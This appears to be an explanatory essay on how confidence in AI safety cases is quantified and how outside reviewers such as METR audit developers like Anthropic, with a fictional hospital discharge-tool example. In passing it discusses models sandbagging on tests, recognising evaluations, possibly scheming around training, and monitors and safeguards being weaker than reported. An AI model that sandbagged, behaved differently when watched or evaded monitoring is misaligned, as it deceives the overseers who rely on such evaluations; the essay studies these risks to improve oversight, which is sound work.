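While a defeater is unresolved, the part of the argument it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that part. If the hospital cannot find out whether the vendor has replaced the model, it cannot rule out that defeater, and its 2026 test does not support its claim about 2027. This is true even if the hospital has no reason to suspect a replacement. The vendor could settle the matter with a single email. Estimating how many errors doctors overlook would take weeks, but the hospital could do it without anyone's help.

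The method also involves measuring how much each piece of evidence contributes. One measure that Barrett and colleagues describe is the assessor's confidence after seeing the evidence minus their confidence before. By this measure, the 500 clean tests of System B added almost 10 percentage points to the initial 90% confidence that there was no flaw, while 3,000 clean drafts added only 2.4 points for a discharge tool with a much rarer possible flaw. A safety case could truthfully report more than 90% confidence after either test, even though testing the discharge tool added little to the confidence the assessor already had.

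### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that releasing a highly capable AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The claim comes from a template that Arthur Goemans and others published in 2024, in which the developer argues that its system is incapable of serious harm. Testers can only check whether the system helps with known kinds of attack, so for kinds that nobody has invented yet, the argument relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and taking the system offline in time.

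The researchers examined one fragment, the claim that the attack would be detected and the system switched off within seven days. Monitoring would have to detect the attack within one day, the developer would have to revise its safety case within five more, and staff would have to switch the system off within another day. Each of these three claims needs evidence and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant, such as that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one. The fragment also assumes that the steps follow each other without delay, which brings it to seven components.

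Barrett and colleagues also listed two defeaters. Attackers have often stayed undetected for weeks, and executives might ignore the shutdown plan because of pressure to keep the system running.

There are two simple ways to combine confidence in the components. If they are independent and all of them must hold, the assessor can multiply:

confidence in the claim = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

The other method adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a component is 1 minus the confidence in it:

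confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

The researchers first assigned invented confidence levels between 60% and 90% to the claim's seven components. Multiplying these levels gave 17% confidence in the claim. Adding the doubts about each component gave 150%, so the lower bound on confidence in the claim was zero. The researchers then calculated the equal confidence, p, needed in each component to reach 95% confidence in the claim. With multiplication, p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.27%. With added doubts, 7d = 0.05, where d is the doubt about each component, so d is about 0.71% and p is about 99.29%.

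A complete safety case would be much larger than this fragment. The same arithmetic for fifty components gives:

| Number of components | Confidence in each | Product | Sum of doubts (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 70% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

Being 99.3% confident means expecting to be wrong about once in 140 such judgements. Nobody has a record that good for predicting whether executives will switch off a profitable product, though a laboratory might have one for a routine measurement.

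Barrett and colleagues tried to get such probabilities from a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which revised their estimates over several rounds. The panel estimated a 62% to 73% chance that each of seven doubts about the cyber argument was justified, and a 19% chance for an eighth, that models might scheme to get around further training. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the results typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates were reproducible, as the researchers wanted, but fifty copies of one model can share the same mistake. The researchers expect that developers would resolve most of these doubts with more work, and that human experts would take part in such panels for now.

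They also caution that the 99.3% result depends on the structure of the argument. Its components are probably not independent, because the same team and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown. In that case, multiplying their confidence levels can give too low a figure for the whole. With fifty components at 99.3%, confidence in the whole could be as high as 99.3% if a single cause would make them all fail together, and as low as 65% if each would fail in different circumstances. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby's later work confirms that the lower bound from the sum of doubts holds without it.

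The other caveat is that adding a line of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence, whereas each extra component in the seven-day argument lowers it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of checking software both by testing it and by analysing its code. If testing leaves a doubt of 5%, code analysis leaves a doubt of 10%, and the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is their product, 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

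This gain depends on the assessor knowing that the two methods have different weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that an assessor is 90% confident of this and multiply again, which lowers the result to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. Their formula seems too cautious here, since a second check would not normally make the first one worse. But the concern that two methods may share weaknesses does apply to AI systems, for example when one language model checks another's drafts.

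Barrett and colleagues found a deeper problem in the last stage of the method, where somebody has to estimate the risk from any remaining doubt about the monitoring before accepting that risk. This requires estimating the damage from a kind of attack that nobody can yet describe. The researchers suggest emphasising resilience more, so that an organisation can withstand an attack it did not foresee, but someone would also have to make the case that the organisation is that resilient.

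### If the argument is wrong

An unsound argument can have a true conclusion. The developer in the cyber example might take nine days to switch off its system and still never face a new kind of attack. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore ask how likely a harm is when the argument against it might be flawed. Let X be the event that the harm occurs and A the event that the argument is sound:

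P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety case that states a risk of 1 in a million has estimated only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose that a reader is 99% confident in the argument and thinks that the harm would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring if the argument failed. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times the stated figure, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer improved its system until the stated risk was 1 in a billion, the reader's total would fall only to 10 in a million. If it instead raised the reader's confidence from 99% to 99.9%, the total would fall to 2 in a million. At the 70% confidence of the fifty-component case, the total would be about 300 in a million.

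The chance of harm if the argument fails is the hardest figure to defend, because it applies to circumstances that whoever made the argument did not foresee. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total chance of harm is about 101 in a million. Buhl and colleagues give, as an example of a safety objective, a limit of 1 in 10 million on the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To accept that this limit is met, a reader who is 99% confident in the safety argument would also have to believe that the annual chance of such an event would be below 1 in 100,000 if the argument failed.

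For the discharge tool the correction is much smaller. Using the same figures of 99% and 1 in 1,000, the invented estimate of one injury in 50,000 discharges becomes about one in 34,000, so the hospital should expect six injuries in ten years instead of four. Ord and colleagues designed the formula for risks with very low stated probabilities and very high stakes, where a small chance of error can outweigh everything in the calculation.

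Some evidence suggests that 1% is not too high an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. According to one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drug administrations that researchers have checked.

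Errors can also enter before the calculation starts. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the calculation from mistakes in the model of the situation and in the theory behind it. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Anthropic and Irregular made an error of this kind when both wrongly believed that their test machines were offline. A safety case for those tests could have failed even with flawless logic, because it would have assumed that the machines were offline.

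A flawed argument can have a correct conclusion. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, a study put the chance that it would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion a year. Its evidence was that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that nobody would be around to make this observation in a place where such a disaster had happened, so survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and found an even lower risk.

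Doubt about an argument tends to raise the estimated risk when the stated probability is as low as 1 in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt can also lower the estimate when the stated probability is moderate. They accept that no argument can remove all doubt about itself. A second, independent argument can still reduce that doubt. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones would keep an electric charge that made them easy to stop, and finally that stars would already have shown the damage if both arguments were wrong.

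### The dispute over numbers

Verbal and numerical estimates of probability can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They also recall that before the Challenger disaster of 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

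Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA. The inventors of most of them had shown only that their technique gave a plausible answer for an example they had chosen. Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where the techniques gave implausible answers and found them for nine of the twelve. In one case, confidence that engineers had identified all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

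Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would never reach that calculation, because they have to accept every step as sound before they assign any numbers, and nobody would accept a list of hazards that was almost certainly incomplete. This deals with the extreme counterexamples but doesn't meet the broader demand for controlled experiments or historical studies, which could show whether safety cases with 95% confidence are right more often than those with 80%.

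The rules for combining confidence are also still changing. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods give low results for any large argument and take little account of its structure. They still consider their older treatment right for arguments like the seven-day claim. For others, they now choose a rule according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. With confidence of 95% in one supporting claim and 90% in another, the results are:

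| How the two claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| Both must hold, and they are independent | 85.5% |
| Each covers a separate half of the risk | 92.5% |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | 99.5% |

The same two inputs produce 29 times as much doubt in the first row as in the last. An assessor who misunderstands how the evidence fits together can therefore make a larger error than one who misjudges the evidence itself.

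Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 engineers who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. In practice, the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend numbers mainly for comparing arguments, finding weak points and deciding how much checking a less critical system needs. Neither side would approve a dangerous system because a calculation came out at 95%. The 99.3% result is likewise best used as a warning that many small doubts add up, since nobody has shown that the percentages match how often such claims prove true.

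### Confirmation bias and the people who check

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the system. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. This bias would distort all the probabilities above, because the calculation omits defeaters that nobody looked for.

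It can be hard to tell from a safety case how much missing knowledge weakens its claim. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that no robust evidence shows that regulation by safety case works, and that industries use it because it seems reasonable. Buhl and colleagues add that such evidence is hard to produce and that most practitioners consider the method effective.

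Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own systems, and propose assigning people to argue the other side. Team members would attack their own argument first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outside reviewers. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend a "red team" that tries to show that a risk is real. In one encouraging example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident, and one person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

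The comparison with a trial is only partly convincing, because in many courts the prosecution must show its evidence to the defence. If the vendor of the discharge tool gives a reviewer only the test results it has chosen, the reviewer can question the logic but cannot discover that another customer found 12 harmful errors. How much outside reviewers can find therefore depends on what developers show them.

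### Claiming only what the evidence supports

When nobody can resolve a defeater, the people making the safety claim can often change it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one, such as that the probability of losses above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. Readers can have more confidence in the weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put a probability in the claim where possible, because engineers then have a target and can change the system to meet it, for example by adding a backup.

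The hospital could make its claim easier to support by narrowing it. It could state that the claim lapses as soon as the vendor changes the model or its instructions, and sign a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of any change. It could also limit the claim to the kinds of patients who were well represented in the sample, which would exclude those with transplanted kidneys.

The hospital can also raise the error rate in the claim from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The claim would then hold even if the doctors had noticed only half of the harmful errors. Suppose the five assumptions are independent and the hospital was originally 95% confident in each. Ignoring the statistical margin in the bound, its confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the new scope makes two of the assumptions practically certain, this rises to 86%. If the hospital is also 99% confident that its doctors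 noticed at least half of the harmful errors, it rises to 89%.

These gains are real only if the hospital does what the claim describes. If the claim excludes transplant patients, staff have to switch the tool off for them, since otherwise those patients face the same risk as before. The hospital should also set the claim's scope before it looks at the results. If it tests twenty wards and then drops the three where doctors found errors, the other seventeen may look safe partly by luck, and the hospital would need a new test to find out.

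A time limit can serve the same purpose for a developer. Buhl and colleagues' sample case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

A claim can also become too narrow to answer the question that matters. Habli and colleagues object that safety cases for the most capable models mostly assess a model's dangerous abilities apart from any particular setting, whereas harm also depends on the software, staff and organisation around it. A developer might show convincingly that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the hospital would learn nothing from this about its discharge letters. The hospital's own narrower claim also leaves practical questions open, including who will write the letters for transplant patients, probably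 without the tool and with errors of their own, and who will decide what to do when the vendor updates the model.

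## How much does deeper access for outside reviewers help?

The fictional hospital cannot find out on its own whether its vendor tuned the discharge tool on the test notes or has since replaced the model. A reviewer with access to the vendor's records might settle both questions in an afternoon, and could share the answers with the hospital without sharing the records. Some developers of the most capable models now give outside reviewers access on similar terms, mostly to check claims about catastrophic harm. Most people will see only the reviewer's conclusion, and its value to them depends on what the reviewer saw and how easily the reviewer could have missed a problem.

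### What each grade of access can answer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three grades. Reviewers with black-box access see only what the model writes, sometimes including its reasoning. A developer can make this access more informative by switching off filters or supplying a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word fragment. White-box access adds the rest of the network's internal activity, the gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further).

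If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous question, a black-box reviewer who asks 30,000 times will see about three such answers and can estimate the rate only roughly. A grey-box reviewer can read the probability from a single run if the answer depends on one word fragment.

Fine-tuning also helps reviewers tell whether a model that fails a hacking test is unable to hack or is performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If its score jumps after brief training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already.

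Even full access to a model may not show what its developer did. A reviewer would not learn from the finished weights of Gemini 4 Argon that Google had applied a penalty to the wrong text in one training run, but might learn it from the training records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes another such case, in which Anthropic disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed at the time. To find a gap like that, a reviewer needs operating records or someone who knows how the filters run.

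| Access | Question it helps to answer | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model do this when someone asks in these ways? | Whether other inputs would produce it |
| Grey-box | How close did the model come to doing it? | Why |
| White-box | Could the model do it after more training, and what inside the network leads to it? | Whatever the tools for reading the network miss |
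| Data and documents | What did the developer train on, test and decide? | Whether the records are complete and correct |
| Staff | Do people follow the written procedures? | What the staff do not know or will not say |

### The 2024 argument and what has changed since

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that reviewers with white-box access can search for harmful inputs more effectively, study the causes of a failure and use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. To know where to look, reviewers also need information about how the developer built and tested the model.

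This is compatible with Piorkowski and colleagues' view that black-box tests are enough for a useful assessment, because the hospital can sample the kind of notes its tool will receive. A reviewer judging whether a model would ever help with a cyberattack has no such sample, because attackers will choose their own inputs.

Part of the 2024 argument for looking inside models has become stronger, because models now recognise many tests and good behaviour in a black-box evaluation is weaker evidence than it was. But interpretability tools still explain only part of what a network does, so a reviewer with the weights may also be unable to tell whether a model would behave as well outside a test. The value of access to records and staff has probably risen most, because several recent failures came from mistakes in how companies trained or tested their models.

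Reviewers' access improved slowly at first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025, often the same as any customer's. Companies sometimes did not name their evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

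METR, the evaluator that Anthropic agreed to let investigate its cybersecurity incidents, received much more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. METR could test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control over the report.

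In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news site article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take on trust. The dates and costs below are rough estimates from January 2026, and the last two dates assume large investments soon after.

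| Level | Length and cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Already |
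| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
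| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The second conclusion is stronger because it depends less on the company's word.

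Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading picture of the developer, for example by examining the main public product while a less protected model runs internally. An audit limited to Anthropic's public products could have missed the break-ins during the company's cybersecurity tests.

The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR staff are among the paper's many authors, though AAL-1 is not a flattering grade. The review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's reviewers read unredacted drafts and other internal material, and relied on Anthropic's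 written answers and interviews with its staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

Written assurances are useful because an employee takes a risk by signing a false statement, but they can show only what the company believes. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic could have assured a reviewer in good faith that its cybersecurity tests ran offline.

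### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them cause harm unnoticed. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that models may be aware they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic thinks.

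Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic offered wider access. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

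METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July 2026. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on their training or the company's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk.

METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outside reader of the public report would therefore have come away with too favourable a view of the safeguards, and could not have corrected it without knowing what the missing examples showed.

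METR had drawn a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

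In either case, someone who reads only "METR agrees" would miss most of what METR found. The reason for the agreement determines how long it lasts. If a model is safe because it is well trained, its successor may be safe too, provided the training still works. But when a model's safety comes from its inability to do much harm, each more capable successor needs a new safety argument.

The doubt about detection affects how far a reader should trust the conclusion even for July. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a risk is low, and that a reviewer would agree 95% of the time if it is. If the risk is in fact high, the reviewer would miss this half the time and agree anyway. When the reviewer agrees, the reader's confidence should rise to

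(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 88%

If deeper access cut the chance of missing a high risk to 10%, the same agreement would raise the reader's confidence to 97%. If the reviewer would agree 95% of the time whether or not the risk was high, confidence would stay at 80%. These figures are invented, and METR has not published any like them, but they illustrate why what a review could have detected matters as much as its verdict.

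### What eleven weeks inside a company added

METR's next review had much deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The review resembles AAL-2 in its length and its access to staff and records, although METR was studying the speed of research, not auditing the whole company.

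METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to notice and correct problems.

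*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how private documents let METR compare Anthropic's public wording with the estimate behind it. In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

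METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its estimate, on the grounds that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

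Deeper access did not remove METR's uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. For example, when METR included models from other developers in its analysis of test scores, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The reviewers already had many documents, though more might settle that question.

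### Leaks, dependence and expiry

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learns how to get around them, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a network's design. Reviewers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

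Companies can reduce these risks, for example by giving reviewers an interface that shows some of a model's internal activity without releasing its weights, or by having them work on company devices on company premises. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out a sealed computing environment that protects both the model and the reviewer's tests. By January 2026 the three organisations had used it only on small systems that were not in production. All these measures take up staff time that may be needed elsewhere.

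A reviewer who works inside a company can also come to depend on it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that taking no payment is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, and adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

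METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that these ties have made METR compliant. METR found a counting error in Anthropic's February report. It then called the August report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and disputed the public wording of that report's section on automated research. But Gyges is right that a developer can stop inviting a reviewer after a bad report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Brundage and colleagues accept that this may put pressure on a reviewer even when payment does not depend on the findings. They want ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

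A developer's control over publication can weaken reviews as evidence even more than friendly reviewers can. Suppose that a developer commissions five independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of missing a high risk, and publishes only a favourable one. Even if the risk is high, there is a 97% chance that at least one review will be favourable. A reader who knew about this practice and was already 80% confident that the risk was low should be barely more confident after reading the published review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but its veto over METR's October review would have allowed it to suppress an unwelcome result. Removing the veto, as Anthropic has since done for the six embedded staff, makes a favourable review more credible.

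Brundage and colleagues also warn that the conclusions of any audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models, filters and tools. They propose that each audit state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors could then examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review each major release, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

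METR's October review came out about three months after the date its conclusion applied to. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they improved about as much in those three months as they previously had in six. METR had agreed mainly because the July models were limited, so its agreement is little evidence about the models Anthropic released in November.

### Relying on evidence that only the reviewer has seen

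People often have good reason to believe experts whose evidence they cannot check. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can consider when deciding which experts to trust: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, how qualified assessors rate them, their interests and biases, and their track record. None of these requires the layperson to repeat the experts' work, but each is currently hard to apply to reviewers of AI systems.

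Arguments are useful only if readers can see enough of them. Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's work, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust reviewers not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Reviewers should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that others can interpret it and see which reviewers are competent. Because of the redactions in November, readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, on a subject where METR itself saw several plausible interpretations.

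Cotra also questions whether reviewers should concentrate on verifying companies' claims, because the claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. For example, two reviewers could see the same evidence and agree that the risk is "low", while one has in mind a probability a hundred times higher than the other's. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this point, since they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims, but acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed and widely accepted standards exist yet.

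Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they all rely on one source. After the November assessment, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that he now expected it to automate the field sooner. That may be a reasonable response to a credible report, but if ten other specialists changed their minds after reading it, all eleven opinions would give a hospital manager only one piece of evidence about Anthropic. A second reviewer with separate access to the records would add much more than those ten specialists.

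Nobody yet licenses these reviewers the way authorities license accountants. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body to inspect the reviewers' work. Until something like that exists, readers have to judge a reviewer's competence and conflicts of interest from what the reviewer discloses.

A track record is especially hard to build for claims about catastrophe. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would still be about 90%, so a reviewer who called the risk negligible throughout would probably look right. Readers can learn more about a reviewer's reliability from smaller, checkable claims, such as whether a company miscounted its survey or whether a model's later test scores match a forecast.

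Reviews like METR's are of limited use to the hospital. They might affect its view of a developer, but they concern catastrophic harm and do not estimate how often a model leaves a changed dose out of a discharge letter. The hospital's tool may also use a different version of the model from the one reviewed, and the reviewers did not examine the vendor's instructions and filters.

The hospital would gain more from a small review of its vendor. It and the vendor's other customers could pay a reviewer to find out whether the vendor tuned the tool on the hospital's test notes, which version of the model has been running since the test, and how many harmful errors other customers have reported. The answers would bear directly on the hospital's safety claim, and the reviewer could give them without revealing any patient's notes or the vendor's code. The hospital would still have to trust the reviewer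 to read the records correctly, but it would no longer need to rely on the vendor's sales staff to describe them.

The reviewer's statement should give the dates and versions it covers, which records the reviewer saw, who chose them and what the vendor refused to show. It should also disclose whether the vendor removed anything before publication and whether the conclusion depends on what it removed. If the vendor will not allow that disclosure, the hospital cannot tell whether a favorable review originally included unfavorable findings.

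## How should one decide when the likelihood of harm is unknown?

The fictional hospital may have to decide about its discharge tool before any reviewer has seen the vendor's records. Suppose the vendor has replaced the model since the doctors checked their 3,000 drafts, so the clean result is only a rough guide to the new version. The managers cannot confidently estimate how often the new version will make a harmful error, but patients going home today still need letters. If the managers delay, the doctors will keep writing the letters unaided, and those letters contain errors too.

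### Does every doubt have a probability?

Bayesians think a person can assign a probability to harm even without data on how often it occurs. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, treated probability as a degree of belief that shows in a person's choices. A manager could be offered one of two lottery tickets with the same prize. The first pays out if the new version of an AI tool makes more harmful errors than doctors do, and the second pays out if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. If the manager prefers the first ticket when the bag holds 10 red balls and the second when it holds 30, there should be a number in between at which they don't mind which ticket they get. That number, as a percentage, is their probability that the tool is worse than the doctors. Bayesians also argue that a person's probabilities should be consistent, because inconsistent ones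 can lead them to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. A manager who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the tool is worse, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't, will spend $1.20 to win exactly $1.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation or from records of many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. A nearly constant share of champagne bottles burst, so a producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone backing an unprecedented venture has no record of similar cases from which to estimate the chance of loss.

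In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem to support Knight. One bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first bag, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first bag for a bet on red implies that red is less than 50% likely in the second, while preferring it for a bet on black implies that red is more than 50% likely. Under Savage's theory these choices are a mistake, but Ellsberg thought that sensible people could stand by them.

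Someone drawing from Ellsberg's second bag knows that the ball will be red or black, but under severe uncertainty people may not know what the possible outcomes are. The discharge tool is an easier case than the general-purpose systems Zanotti and colleagues have in mind, because it does one job and doctors can count its errors. A kind of cyberattack nobody has invented yet is much closer to a case of severe uncertainty.

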